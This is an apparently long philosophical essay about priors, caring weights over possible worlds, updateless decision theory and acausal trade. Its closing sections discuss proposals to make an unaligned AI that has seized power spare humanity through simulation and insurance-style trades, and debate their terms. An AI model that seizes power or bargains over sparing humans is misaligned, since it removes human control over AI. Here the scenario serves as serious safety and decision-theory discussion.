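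He himself doubts Bigfoot from experience, having looked into many rooms without finding him and read about other people not meeting him. But past rooms are evidence about this one only if the world is regular. On 31 May 2026, all the evidence fitted the hypothesis that the sun would rise every day until 1 June and never again. Solomonoff's simplicity weighting would supply a standard for favouring regular worlds, because a program with a special clause for one date or room is longer than the same program without it. Nobody can run the full calculation, but Matolcsi could still tell his friend that the result would be nowhere near 50%.

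The friend answers that some convoluted universal Turing machine has "Bigfoot next door at this moment" built into its programming language, so the hypothesis is very short on that machine. Defenders of Solomonoff's method point out that switching machines changes the weights by at most a fixed factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. Matolcsi replies that he doesn't have unlimited evidence, and he has to decide whether to go next door, where Bigfoot might eat him.

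On the caring reading, one would ask the friend about other rooms. If he walks into kitchens and offices without worrying about Bigfoot, he has almost certainly either made the same kind of mistake as Tom or doesn't mean his 50%. This covers practically everyone who might say such a thing. A friend who really gave half his concern to worlds with Bigfoot behind this door and no other would be stranger than anyone we have met, and on the caring reading we could only hope that he reconsiders.

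### Whether belief does better

Treating a prior as a belief about the world seems to offer a firmer answer to whether it can be wrong. One of the 2014 commenters gave the ordinary view: if he lives in a simple world, he wants to believe that he does, and the way to find out is to look. Kokotajlo, though a critic of care weights, replied that a world that looks simple could also be complex, because the data never single out one theory. Looking helps only people who already have a prior, so those who treat priors as beliefs must choose one, just as those who treat them as measures of caring must.

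According to *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote influentially on probability, held firmly that probability is in the mind, but also that there is only one correct prior for a given state of information. If he was right, Matolcsi's friend has a wrong prior, and so do Vera and at least one of the collider camps. On the belief reading, all the cases that pass Garrabrant's test would then be errors.

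Nobody has found that prior for whole worlds. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine and gives no weight to any world that a computer program couldn't produce. Matolcsi recalls a puzzle of Dai's in which aliens who have proved honest and kind say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. Someone who took Solomonoff's prior as the standard of correct belief would have to be certain that the aliens were mistaken or lying, which seems like a fault in the standard.

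If there is no single correct prior, Vera can be accused only of reasoning badly from her own starting point, whether her prior measures belief or caring. *PSA*, a recent LessWrong post about how to put a measure over all possible realities, describes drawbacks in both approaches. It calls a caring measure "a bit unmotivated", on the grounds that our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences.

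On the belief reading, even an arbitrary prior can be wrong about the actual world, though the believer reasoned perfectly and had no way to know better. When the door opens on an empty room, the friend's 50% was a worse guess than Matolcsi's tiny figure. When no particle appears, the first collider camp's 0.9 was a worse guess than the second's 0.1. On the caring reading, everyone can still agree that the room is empty and that no particle appeared, but the friend can say he was never trying to match this world in particular. In the case of the room, that sounds like an evasion, because he can check a thousand other rooms and will want to be right about them. The losing collider camp could say it more plausibly, since the two camps' weightings might disagree about very little else that anyone can test.

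## Simple worlds against dramatic worlds: where the weights come from

Garrabrant weights worlds by simplicity because that feels to him like caring about everyone equally. In 2014 Fallenstein accepted most of his view but had a preference that simplicity weighting gets wrong.

### A voice that everyone hears

The test case in Fallenstein's post is the voice that announces a multiverse without a measure. A world with the voice needs a longer program than the same world without it, because the program must specify the bell, the words and their timing as well as the ordinary laws of physics. If these details take 1,000 extra bits, simplicity weighting gives the world with the voice about 10³⁰¹ times less weight.

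One plan is to live as though existence were real, and some things had more of it than others, until you hear the voice or have some other experience as plainly out of order. Until then, you spend time working out what existence might be, and you avoid acts that would kill you if existence matters. After that, you do whatever is best in a multiverse without a measure. Under simplicity weighting this plan is silly, because it makes you wrong in the worlds with nearly all the weight so that you can be right in worlds with almost none, but Fallenstein thought it was a rather good plan.

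One reason is that Fallenstein cares less about the disorderly worlds, but not that much less. The other is that if "really exists" means something, then whether you get to experience tomorrow matters much more than the difference between a simple world and a simple world with one odd event in it.

Fallenstein gives no numbers, but the way the two reasons work together can be illustrated with made-up ones. Suppose you give the multiverse without a measure a probability of 0.9 and real existence 0.1. Acting rightly is worth 1 in total if the first is true and 5 if the second is. Let s be the share of your concern that goes to worlds where nothing disorderly ever happens. The plan loses you 0.9 × s and gains you 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If s is close to 1, as it is under simplicity weighting, the plan loses more than it gains. If s is 0.5, the loss is 0.45, and the plan is slightly better than ignoring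 the possibility of real existence.

This leniency has a limit because there are so many disorderly worlds. The voice could say anything on any day, or purple pumpkins could fall from the sky. If each of these worlds had a hundredth of the orderly world's weight, a few hundred of them would outweigh it, and there are far more than that. So Fallenstein can give a large weight only to the whole class of worlds with a "single obviously disorderly event", and the worlds in that class must share it. The class is easy to describe in human terms but hard to describe to a computer.

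### Whose simplicity?

Fallenstein specified that the plan is silly if you measure simplicity on a machine that you and I would call simple. Suppose the laws of physics take 300 bits on such a machine, and the laws with the voice take 1,300. On a machine with the voice built in, like the one that favoured Bigfoot, the two worlds might take 310 and 320 bits. The world with the voice then has about a thousandth of the weight of the world without it, which is much closer to Fallenstein's intuition. So Fallenstein and Garrabrant may disagree partly about which machine to use.

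With enough evidence, the choice of machine stops mattering for forecasts. Once the hour of the announcement has passed without one, users of both machines expect the same things. But an agent deciding whether to pay Omega, or to trade with a partner it can never meet, has to compare the world it sees with worlds that its observations exclude. It makes that comparison with its original weights, so no amount of evidence will make the two users' weights agree.

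Reducing Suffering's *why does physics exist* points out that, for any measure over all universes, we can ask why it is that one rather than another. If the measure represents how much a person cares about each universe, the question becomes why she cares in that pattern.

### What a finite brain can care about

Dai replied under Fallenstein's post, explaining why simplicity weighting looks attractive even if it is wrong. As he understands the original motivation, Solomonoff's universal prior is not too far from the right prior, whatever that is, as long as the right prior is computable, so nobody needed to show that the universal prior was itself the right one. If a 20-bit program computes the right prior, the universal prior gives every history at least about a millionth of the weight that the right prior gives it. With enough observations, its forecasts catch up with those of the right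 prior.

He then applied the argument to caring. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so whatever pattern our caring follows has a finite description and can't be too far from some universal prior. An agent that used that prior would look fairly sensible to us, "even though it's actually using the wrong values from our perspective."

This guarantees only that the universal prior gives some weight to every world you care about. The prior may also give weight to any number of worlds you don't care about, and the weight it gives to those you do can be extremely small. If it takes a million bits to write down how you distribute your concern, the universal prior might give your favourite worlds only 1/2^1,000,000 of the weight you give them. A finite brain can also easily care most about worlds full of dragons, so the limit on how much information a brain can hold doesn't by itself favour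 simple laws.

Dai was ultimately wary of saying that we do, or should, care more about simple worlds. He found some other distribution of concern just as plausible and thought the universal prior might be a distraction. He thought progress would need a better account of what it means for certain values to be the ones we should have, and for an answer to a philosophical problem to be correct.

Nesov doubted that "the complexity of a world" had a clear meaning, since nobody had explained what it takes for a program to describe a world. He would apply simplicity to the agent's internal picture of events and to how that picture changes. If he is right, simplicity should be measured in the language the agent thinks in, and the language people think in can describe miracles briefly.

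### Golden obelisks and printed worlds

David Matolcsi objects to simplicity weighting because of what it would lead people to do. He first points out that weighting whole worlds is not enough. Suppose a world whose laws take n bits gets a weight of 1 in 2ⁿ, and for every n, some such world has more than 2ⁿ planets. Each of these worlds then adds more than 1 to the weighted number of planets, so the total is infinite. One must therefore also divide each world's weight among the places and moments inside it. An approach called UDASSA also does this by simplicity, giving more weight to moments that take fewer bits to locate.

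People could exploit this rule. Locating one civilisation among billions takes a long description. If that civilisation builds a golden obelisk bigger than any other in the universe, the short description "the place with the biggest obelisk" will locate it, and a party held around the obelisk will count for much more. Its neighbours have the same incentive, so everybody ends up devoting large amounts of resources to obelisks.

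In another of Matolcsi's cases, people design a pleasant world that never runs down and include copies of their own minds in its program. The program is extremely long, so the world has almost no weight, and their own universe is too small to run it. They print copies of the program across the galaxies. The world now has a short description, as the one specified by the most common text in a universe with certain laws. By the formula, it has become far more important, though nothing in it has changed.

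An updateless agent usually can't influence its own prior, but here it can, because the weight of the pleasant world depends on whether agents like it would print the program. Anyone who thinks the formula measures how real a world is has to accept that printing makes the pleasant world more real. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats the weights as a measure of how much he cares about each world, and he declines to print the program. He expects that the weights he finally settles on will have some kind of "no shenanigans" clause, and he doesn't feel obliged to make his morals mathematically elegant.

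### Many weightings, each with a ceiling

Once he has given up the formula, Matolcsi sees no reason to give simplicity the main role. He is a mathematician by training and likes simple laws, but he also likes other things about worlds. He could rank all possible worlds by how dramatic they are and give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. These weights also add up to one, and he finds them about as compelling as simplicity-based weights. Drama may seem too vague to rank, but he answers that he was already trying to maximise goodness, which is no easier to define.

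He calls his framework Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. It replaces a single prior with a weighted collection of distributions, each spreading concern over worlds and moments differently. Some are based on the simplicity of physical laws. Others, which he calls mystical, favour the most dramatic, the best or the worst moments. He estimates that all versions of mathematical simplicity together get about 0.1% of his concern, though he says he made that figure up.

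Weighting by goodness is easy to confuse with valuing goodness. Most people want there to be more happiness, but someone who also weights by happiness thinks it is more important to improve the happiest places than the others. Matolcsi explained to a confused reader that such a person tries to make things better on the assumption that Leibniz was right that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

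Each distribution can contribute only a limited amount of value. Suppose a distribution with a weight of 2% covers all the space and time in our universe. Filling all of it with joy would satisfy 2% of Matolcsi's values. Raising the joyful fraction from 0.002 to 0.003 would add 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. The distribution would still count for 2% if he discovered a hundred times as many stars as he expected. If he discovers that he can't affect a noticeable part of it, he has to look for value in the other distributions.

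The ceilings help with Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by chance out of disorder. Some of his distributions may contain almost nothing else, and without ceilings, the number of these brains could outweigh everything else. With ceilings, such a distribution has only its own small weight, and since hardly any Boltzmann brains have orderly experiences, a person with an orderly life can do almost nothing for it. The ceilings are an extra choice about values. A reader noted that this solution is independent of the caring reading, because one could also decide that Boltzmann brains don't matter much.

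Matolcsi first pictured the distributions as members of a parliament who bargain with each other, much like the hypotheses in Demski's proposal. He couldn't find a case where bargaining made a difference, so he just adds up the results.

### Why it matters that we see no dragons

Even if 99.9% of his concern lies elsewhere, Matolcsi doesn't behave very strangely, because he asks which worlds his acts can affect. A reader asked what kind of update this was, given that Matolcsi had thrown out probabilities. He replied that a good policy for someone who cares about worlds with and without dragons is to get a sword only if they have seen a lot of dragons. Seeing no dragons only determines which part of the policy to follow.

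Suppose 0.9 of your concern is for dragon worlds and 0.1 is for worlds without dragons, and 1% of people in dragon worlds never see a dragon. A sword costs 1 and saves you 10 if there are dragons. If you have seen dragons, buying a sword is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 9, or about 8. If you haven't, it is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 9 − 0.1 × 1, or about −0.02, so you don't buy it.

You still care about the dragon worlds with weight 0.9. Suppose you have seen no dragons and Omega asks you for a payment of 1. If Omega predicted that you would pay, it has given 0.2 to everyone who does see dragons. Under your original weights, paying is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.178, and costs 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109, so you should pay. An agent that had updated on the absence of dragons would refuse. Seeing no dragons makes you give up swords because a sword here does nothing for people in the dragon worlds, but when an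 action here would help them, you still give those worlds their full original weight.

### From 99.9% of concern to 1% of influence

Matolcsi applies this to a world that appears to run on a few simple laws. His actions there plainly affect the simple worlds, which get 0.1% of his concern. They affect the most dramatic worlds only through some roundabout story, such as a deity in the most dramatic world who likes to raise its heirs in places that look simple, and who will one day pull him out and give him some power. But the deity might as easily have chosen places designed for beauty, or for any of a thousand other qualities. He therefore gives the story about simple-looking places the same 0.1% that he gives simplicity, then cuts it to a quarter of that because such stories are somewhat unnatural.

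That leaves 0.1% for the simple worlds and about 0.025% for everything else, so everything else gets 0.025 ÷ 0.125, or 20%, of his influence.

Matolcsi says that the made-up 0.1% doesn't matter because it appears on both sides of the sum. This is nearly right, but only if the two figures are equal. With 1% in both places the result is still about 20%, and with 50% it falls only to 11%. A reader asked why the two figures should be related at all, and Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to value simple physics in particular. The following figures show how much the result depends on this answer. They keep his own concern for simplicity at 0.1% and change only the figure for the deity.

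| Weight on the deity choosing simple-looking worlds | After cutting to a quarter | Share of his influence on non-simple distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0025% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 71% |

If beings in exotic worlds value simple physics ten times as much as Matolcsi does, he mostly influences them. His argument depends on unknown deities having the same tastes as he does.

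He then lowers the 20% twice. He thinks he lives at a crucial time for the future, which gives him much more influence over worlds like ours than a 13th-century peasant had, but it is unclear whether he is any better placed than the peasant to impress a deity. This takes the share to 10%. He also has some idea of how to help if the world is as it seems, but almost none of what a deity with inscrutable motives would want, and this takes it to 1%. As ratios, the shares are 1 to 4, 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so the second reduction shrinks the exotic side by a factor of 11, far more than the first. It is also the step he supports with the least calculation. He says the numbers are "kind of made up", though the conclusion feels roughly right to him.

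With the remaining 1%, he would try to become wiser and more virtuous, since that should be useful in almost any world where he might wake up. He suggests maybe calling his grandparents a bit more often.

Existing religions seem to reduce his ignorance, because they come with instructions. Starting from the same 20%, he divides by 100 because God would have to send some prophets and yet leave the world looking godless. He divides by 5 because most religions say little about the distant future, where he thinks he has unusual influence, and by 3 because they leave out much that he cares about. The result is about 1 in 7,500, which he rounds to 1 in 10,000. In an ordinary calculation even that could outweigh everything else, since heaven lasts forever, but his ceilings limit the weight of an infinite reward to 1 in 10,000.

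### Has the simplicity prior already seen the evidence?

Matolcsi imagines that a voice from a burning bush tells you this is the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and gives you a convincing explanation of why there is evil in it. He asks whether you would walk away because you had already decided to care only about simple worlds. He thinks starting from simplicity alone is cheating, because that prior appeals to you after seeing physics experiments succeed, so it already contains the evidence. In his view, the honest approach is to start with everything that sounds appealing and let what you see of the world bring you back to simplicity.

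Matolcsi's burning bush example is a little unfair to his opponents, because simplicity weighting doesn't rule out a world of spirits. Someone who follows it would suspect a hoax at first, but if miracles kept happening, they would come to favor a world with a deity. Matolcsi has shown that such a person might be very slow to change their mind, which was Fallenstein's complaint about steep weights.

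The charge of hidden evidence is most serious if the weights are beliefs. If you choose a prior because it fits what you have seen, and then update it on the same observations, you count them twice. If the weights are concerns, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. People come to love a landscape by growing up in it, and this doesn't count any evidence twice. But the charge still weakens the claim that simplicity is a natural starting point for any mind.

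It also applies to Matolcsi's alternatives, since he too learned about drama, beauty and mercy in this world. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, a reader asked what the prior was supposed to be prior to, because even an intuition about which physics is simple comes from experience. Nobody in that exchange said what a person with no experience would care about.

Matolcsi also favors simplicity in his own scheme. He cuts the weight of the roundabout stories to a quarter because they are unnatural, and he generally gives more weight to broad, generic distributions than to narrow, specific ones. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, since weights on infinitely many descriptions can add up to one only if nearly all of them are tiny. Ranking worlds by drama meets this requirement as well as ranking them by program length does, so a person still has to choose which worlds get the most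 weight.

### Weights that one can adjust

Matolcsi himself points out the main danger, which is that he can invent weights for each puzzle to get the answer he wanted. One of his examples can be used to check for this.

In one thought experiment, physicists find two theories equally convincing. Both say there are a million worlds, each with a different value of some constant from 1 to 1,000,000. On theory A life is possible in all of them, and on theory B in only one, though B doesn't say which. We find that our constant is 343,551. A rule that favours theories with more observers like us gives B a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi thinks this is too harsh, since it would stop us from ever believing that life needs special conditions.

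He gives some weight, say 0.5, to a distribution over all the inhabited worlds of both theories. He gives a tenth as much, 0.05, to A's inhabited worlds as a group, and the same to B's one inhabited world. Almost all of the 0.5 goes to A's worlds, because there are a million of them. If he can affect only inhabited worlds, the share of his influence that depends on B is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or 8.3%, which sounds about right to him.

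His only rule for the smaller weights is that their sum must be less than the weight they divide. So each could be anything from 0 to just under 0.25, and B's share could be anything from almost nothing to almost 25%. Within that range, the answer is whatever he finds reasonable. His choice of weight matters less when the evidence is strong. If B had named 343,551 in advance, he could affect only a millionth of the first two distributions but all of the third. He would then bet as if B were nearly certain, whatever weight he had chosen, unless it was tiny.

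Giving inhabited worlds separate weight also leads to what Matolcsi calls the weirdest conclusion of his framework, and the one he is least comfortable with. Consider someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and two equally weighted branches of our history. In one, intelligent velociraptors fill the stars with misery, scored as −1. If humanity dies out in the other, the average over inhabited branches is −1. If humanity survives there and fills its stars with lives free of suffering, scored as 0, the average is −0.5. So this person should want humanity to spread, even though that helps none of the velociraptors' victims. Matolcsi tentatively accepts this conclusion, partly because without those distributions he would lose his answer about the constant.

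## A trade with a partner who never existed

Matolcsi can pick weights that suit him as long as he acts alone. An agent that wants to trade across worlds also has to take its partner's weights into account.

### What a forest costs in libraries

Of the pair who build libraries and plant forests for each other, A wants forests and lives only in world 1, while B wants libraries and lives only in world 2. A unit of A's labour yields one forest or k libraries, and a unit of B's labour yields one library or k forests. Each forest is worth 1 to A and each library is worth 1 to B, whichever world it is in. Each gives a care weight of 0.6 to its own world and 0.4 to the other.

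Suppose A spends x units of labour on libraries and B spends y units on forests. A gives up x forests at home, a loss of 0.6x, and gains ky forests in world 2, worth 0.4ky. B loses 0.6y and gains 0.4kx. So A comes out ahead if y/x is more than 1.5/k, and B comes out ahead if y/x is less than k/1.5. Both can come out ahead only if 1.5/k is less than k/1.5, which requires k to be more than 1.5.

If k is 2, both sides benefit at any exchange rate between 0.75 and 1.33. For example, if they trade ten units for ten, each side gives up 6 in value and gains 8. If k is 1.4, each side gives up 6 in the same trade but gains only 5.6, and no other rate would benefit both sides.

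The arithmetic doesn't determine which rate within the workable range A and B would trade at. *Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) argues that each universe should make whatever it is comparatively good at making. It also argues that if somebody elsewhere badly wants one small pattern to appear in our universe, nobody here can demand much in return, because others here would accept less. If A had many rivals in world 1, the rate would fall towards A's minimum of 0.75.

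For any weights, write a₁ and a₂ for A's weights on the two worlds and b₁ and b₂ for B's. The condition becomes

k² > (a₁ ÷ a₂) × (b₂ ÷ b₁).

| A's weights on worlds 1 and 2 | B's weights on worlds 1 and 2 | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 2.45 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.80 |
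| 1 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | no k is enough |

When k equals 1, neither side is better at making what the other wants, and a trade needs a₂/a₁ to exceed b₂/b₁. Each side must give the other's world more relative weight than the other side gives it. A can still care most about its own world, as in the fifth row. There, if A gives one unit and B gives two, A gives up 0.6 and gains 0.8, while B gives up 0.6 and gains 0.7. Stein-Perlman also says that disagreements about the prior and about the weights on various universes may create opportunities for trade.

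If A updates, the last row applies. A sees that it is in world 1 and sets the probability of world 2 to zero. The deal then scores 0 × ky − 1 × x, a loss of x however large k is. If B can predict this, B won't plant anything either.

If only one world is actual, A might understandably update. If that world is world 1, A has spent its labour on libraries it doesn't want, and nobody has planted a forest, because B never existed. If it is world 2, B has planted a forest for A, who never existed. Either way, the only trader who exists is worse off than if it had refused, and it has served the values of somebody who doesn't exist.

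### Three things existence might do

Most people would say the trade fails because one partner doesn't exist. The partner's existence might matter because it gives their world its weight, makes them predictable, or gives the living trader a reason to deliver after learning the facts.

On the belief reading, A's weight of 0.4 on world 2 is how likely that world was to be the actual one before A had observed anything. Updateless decision theory keeps this weight after A learns that world 2 isn't actual, so it already lets A trade with a partner who doesn't exist, provided that the partner had some chance of existing. The caring reading drops this condition. A might always have been certain that world 2 isn't actual and still care about its forests. Garrabrant, who denies that existence is a real property, similarly cares about creatures on a grid that nobody ever ran.

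It is less obvious how an agent could predict a partner who never existed. LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal Trade*, last edited in 2025, lists several ways in which one agent might predict another it can't contact. It might know the other's source code, notice that the two of them think alike, or simulate the other. It might also know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain goals. None of these requires the partner to be running anywhere, because what a program would do is a fact about the program even if it is never run, as with Fallenstein's l-zombies.

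*Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) suggests that people already trade with counterfactual partners. You help your neighbour, and in the situation where your places are reversed, your neighbour's counterpart helps yours. A commenter, Lumifer, asked "how one can engage in trade with a figment of one's own imagination." owencb answered that the counterparts may be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that the imaginary trade may be a convenient rule that leads real people to treat each other better. Lumifer replied that if the counterparts are real, they aren't counterfactual, which seems correct. The second answer doesn't describe a trade with an imaginary person either, since the people who benefit are real.

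I think a better reply is that A can't make B do whatever A likes, as an author can with a figment. A can be wrong about whether B would plant forests, just as someone working out a chess program's move on paper can be wrong about the move. If B's choice is fixed in this way, A isn't making it up.

Existence would still help A decide which partner to think about, because a real neighbour is a definite person. There are endless possible agents, and for each one that would reward A for building libraries, there may be another that would reward A for not building them. owencb relies on some counterfactual situations being more salient than others, and a reader pointed out that this soon fails. A slave-owner in the early 19th century can hardly picture swapping places with his slave, because whatever put one of them in power would have to be different, and then both of them would be different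 people. owencb agreed that such cases are underspecified and that people would be less confident of finding a partner in them.

In ordinary trade, the customer's existence matters most at delivery, because a real customer can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Acausal traders can do none of these things, even when both are real. According to the LessWrong entry, if a trader plans to back out at the last moment, its partner will foresee this and not deliver. If the partner is real, this can give the trader a reason to deliver even after updating, since by cheating it would learn that its partner had probably cheated too. If the partner isn't real, the trader loses nothing in the actual world by cheating.

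Under updateless decision theory, A should still deliver, because delivering is part of the best policy. On the belief reading, existence therefore plays none of the three roles, but the only reason to deliver is that the policy was a good one before A knew which world was actual. On the caring reading, A has a current reason to deliver, because it still cares about the forests in world 2.

A proposal about AI shows why that current reason matters. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that if people come safely through the arrival of AIs far more capable than they are, they should simulate worlds in which such an AI seized power. They should then give ten real planets to each simulated AI that left the people on Earth alone. An AI that has really seized power can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it is better off sparing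 one planet. Matolcsi considers this equivalent to acausal trade between the worlds where people succeed and the worlds where they fail.

Matolcsi worried that the survivors wouldn't give up the planets. A million years from now, when he and his friends were safe, giving up ten planets for people in other worlds would look like a bad bargain, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. Wei Dai asked why a future self would honour that commitment, since an adult would ignore a childhood pledge to spend any fortune he made on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought that a solemn pledge of one part in a hundred million would usually hold. Dai doubted that people in the far future would feel they owed their former selves anything.

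The survivor is in A's position. If he still cares about the worlds where people died, he will pay without a pledge. If he has stopped caring, then on the belief reading the updateless rule requires him to keep the bargain for the sake of worlds he believes are not actual.

### Insurance that arrives too late

In *Acausal trade* (2017), Stuart Armstrong objects to bargains of this kind when one side never existed. He starts from the usual argument for decision theories like the updateless one, that agents profit by adopting them. A causal reasoner does badly in Newcomb's problem and would rewrite itself to do better if it could. It would also rewrite itself to pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging, if it thought of the problem early enough.

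Suppose the agent first hears of the mugging when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. There may still be philosophical arguments for paying, but the agent can no longer expect to profit from it. Armstrong illustrates this by replacing the coin toss with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. Before doing the multiplication, the agent could commit to treating the answer as uncertain, but it seems clear to Armstrong that it should just multiply. He also sees no reason for an agent lucky enough to learn the good news first to give up that advantage.

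Most agents can rewrite themselves before a problem arises, but an agent that doesn't exist yet can't. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that there was a 50-50 chance that someone with radically different and stupid values, V′, would have been born instead of you, with your values, V. You gain nothing by doing anything for V′. If Omega had simulated both of you beforehand, the two simulations could have made a deal that benefited your simulation, though never you. If you can't tell whether you are the simulation, agreeing to the deal may benefit you. Otherwise, it comes too late to benefit you, because you already exist.

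He adds that an updateless agent that refused the deal would never benefit from changing its mind. People aren't ideal agents of that kind anyway, so they don't have to accept the deal, and neither do the machines they build. Besides the simulations, the only exception he allows is that joining a large network of agents could be worthwhile if the network had committed itself to such deals and enforced them.

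In the two-world arithmetic, Omega's 50-50 chance would give each world a weight of 0.5. If V and V′ shared those weights, a trade would benefit both whenever k was more than 1. Armstrong objects that nobody ever held those weights. Before Omega tossed its coin in the mugging, there was someone who gave heads a probability of 0.5 and wanted her later self to pay, but no such person existed before your birth. Anyone who defends the deal on the belief reading must explain why you should follow a prior from a standpoint you never occupied.

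Armstrong had excluded these deals from the simple model in the introduction to his series, also from 2017. In that model, agents are in separate rooms, each exists with some probability, and each can act only in its own room. They may trade favours, but they have no duty to serve values they merely might have had, or to help others who give nothing back. Armstrong warns that changing this assumption could reduce acausal trade to maximising a single utility function drawn from a universal prior.

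The difference shows up if world 2 is barren, so that B can't plant anything. A then gets nothing from B, and there is no trade. But if everyone maximised one sum that counted A's and B's values equally and gave each world a weight of 0.5, A would still have to spend all its labour on libraries whenever k was more than 1, because labour in world 1 adds more to the sum that way. This is much more demanding than an exchange, and the caring reading requires only that A act on its own weights and its own love of forests.

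### Whether the dispute is only about values

Armstrong concedes at the end that we would want such deals if all possible worlds were as real as this one (modal realism) and we cared about the worlds in which we never existed, "but that is just classical acausal trade." He sees no philosophical distinction between another world and a part of our own that we can't affect.

This covers much of the caring reading. Someone who gives world 2 a weight of 0.4 should trade with B if k is more than 1.5, and someone who gives it zero should refuse at any k. Armstrong could accept both statements, at least if world 2 is real. The caring reading gives no argument against the second person, just as it gave none against the refuser in the mugging. So Armstrong's view and the caring reading differ mostly over how much people do care.

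The dispute with a defender of the belief reading is harder to reduce to values. In a discussion under Matolcsi's post, DiGiovanni repeated that he cares only about the real world. He thinks the standard reason for acting as though one cared about unreal worlds is that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time, and he finds no independent support for that requirement.

Dai found this puzzling. If you care only about the real world and are sure there is only one, you will sometimes want to bind your later self, even though it will know more about which world is real. It seems strange to overrule someone who has the same goals and better information. The conflict made more sense to Dai in an agent whose concern narrows in response to what it observes, but he found that form of altruism counterintuitive.

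DiGiovanni replied with the example of a man stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if the driver predicts that the man will pay when they reach a cash machine. In the desert, the man is better off if the driver predicts payment, but at the cash machine he is better off keeping his money. DiGiovanni thinks the man's incentives change because his position changes, and that it would be confusing to call this a difference in values.

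Dai's puzzle depends on an earlier self who would have wanted the payment. Armstrong's case has none, so a person who cares only about the real world can refuse to help V′ without disagreeing with his past self. I think this makes refusing easiest in Armstrong's case and harder in the mugging. Dai, arguing the other side, wrote in the same exchange that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he knows of no specific approach that seems better.

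Another question is whether anyone can sensibly care about what never exists. Armstrong's concession assumes that the other worlds are real, and Garrabrant drops that assumption. The LessWrong entry defends such concern with two examples: we are upset to read that someone has destroyed an ancient artefact, even if other reports claim it never existed, and we grow attached to fictional characters. The artefact example seems to support the opposite view. We are upset because the story might be true, and we are relieved if it turns out to be false. Fictional characters are a better example, but a reader who cries over a starving child in a novel doesn't give up anything to help her.

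One reader of *Universes can specialize* objected that trade works by moving goods to the people who want them, and he couldn't see how he would benefit from things made in a universe that can't send them here. Stein-Perlman replied that the argument does depend on caring about goods in other universes, and that he cares about them a lot and expects many other people will too.

### Partners who turn out not to exist

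Participants in the discussion under Matolcsi's post went on to ask what a partner is worth if it probably doesn't exist. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, proposed mutual insurance for civilisations that are about to build very capable machines and don't know whether they will keep control of them. Civilisations that kept control would use a small share of their resources to reward machines that defeated other civilisations but spared the inhabitants.

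Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought that competent civilisations would decline the trade, just as people don't pool their cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that you would want to join the pool at the age of ten, before you started smoking.

James Faville then argued that trading with partners who don't exist is normal. He meant partners who have some chance of existing by a less informed prior but turn out not to exist once all the facts are in. Some of them are averse to risk and will offer very attractive terms, and including them gives a trader more partners to choose from. But the trader more often spends resources and gets nothing in the actual world, so the partner has to offer enough to make up for that, as Omega does with its $10,000. Faville expects that partners will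 very often be able to do so.

He made an exception for people buying insurance. They want to be sure that things don't go terribly, so a fantastic offer from someone who probably isn't there is of little use to them. Suppose a buyer can get a promise of 10 from a partner who certainly exists, or of 100 from a partner with a 15% chance of existing. Anything above 5 would save him. The second promise is worth 15 on average, but the first always saves him. Faville noted that such a buyer might still make some risky trades first to build up resources, then spend those resources on a safer guarantee.

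The exception assumes that there is a fact about which partners exist. Garrabrant thinks there isn't. A buyer who agreed with him would be choosing between some help in every world he cares about and a lot of help in worlds that get 15% of his concern. He might still prefer to spread the help around, but that would be a preference about how good things are distributed across worlds, like a wish for variety or fairness, and not a way to reduce risk.

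Faville thought Soares would refuse trades with partners who don't exist, but wasn't sure because Soares hadn't said so. What Soares has written suggests he would accept them. He would pay the driver without having made any commitment, because when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He also thinks some competent civilisations will give up resources for the sake of branches of history that went wrong, because their "counterfactuals don't come with little labels" marking one branch as real.

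Soares instead objected that Greenblatt's insurance is valid only if a civilisation decides to join without taking its own competence into account. He thought it might be fine to ignore a distant digit of pi in return for a payment, but saw a problem with ignoring how well you reason while you reason about a contract. He compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Faville replied that the actual trader would be an AI that humanity builds later if all goes well. That AI could ignore its makers' competence as easily as a digit of pi, because their competence needn't have much to do with how it thinks.

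They also differed about the size of the discount. Soares thinks it about 85% likely that people will lose control, but he also thinks the outcome may be nearly settled already. If so, the worlds in which people win could have almost no weight compared with those in which they lose. For example, he suggested, winning might take 75 lucky quantum events in a row, each with even odds. Faville answered that partners should use the chance of success as estimated before anyone has worked out the facts that settle it, which is about 15% by Soares's estimate.

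The fourth row of the table shows what each figure would mean. Suppose people lose in world 1, which has a weight of 0.85, and win in world 2, which has a weight of 0.15. If both traders share these weights, the condition is that k exceeds 1, however unlikely world 2 is. The low weight affects only the rate. If k is 2, the trader in world 2 must give between about 2.8 and 11.3 units for each unit it wants in world 1. If winning takes 75 lucky events, the rate is around 4 × 10²² to one. Soares said that on those odds the survivors would struggle to get a single star for the losers even if they gave all the matter in their universe. A partner who probably doesn't exist can therefore still trade, but it has to give more, and it may not own enough.

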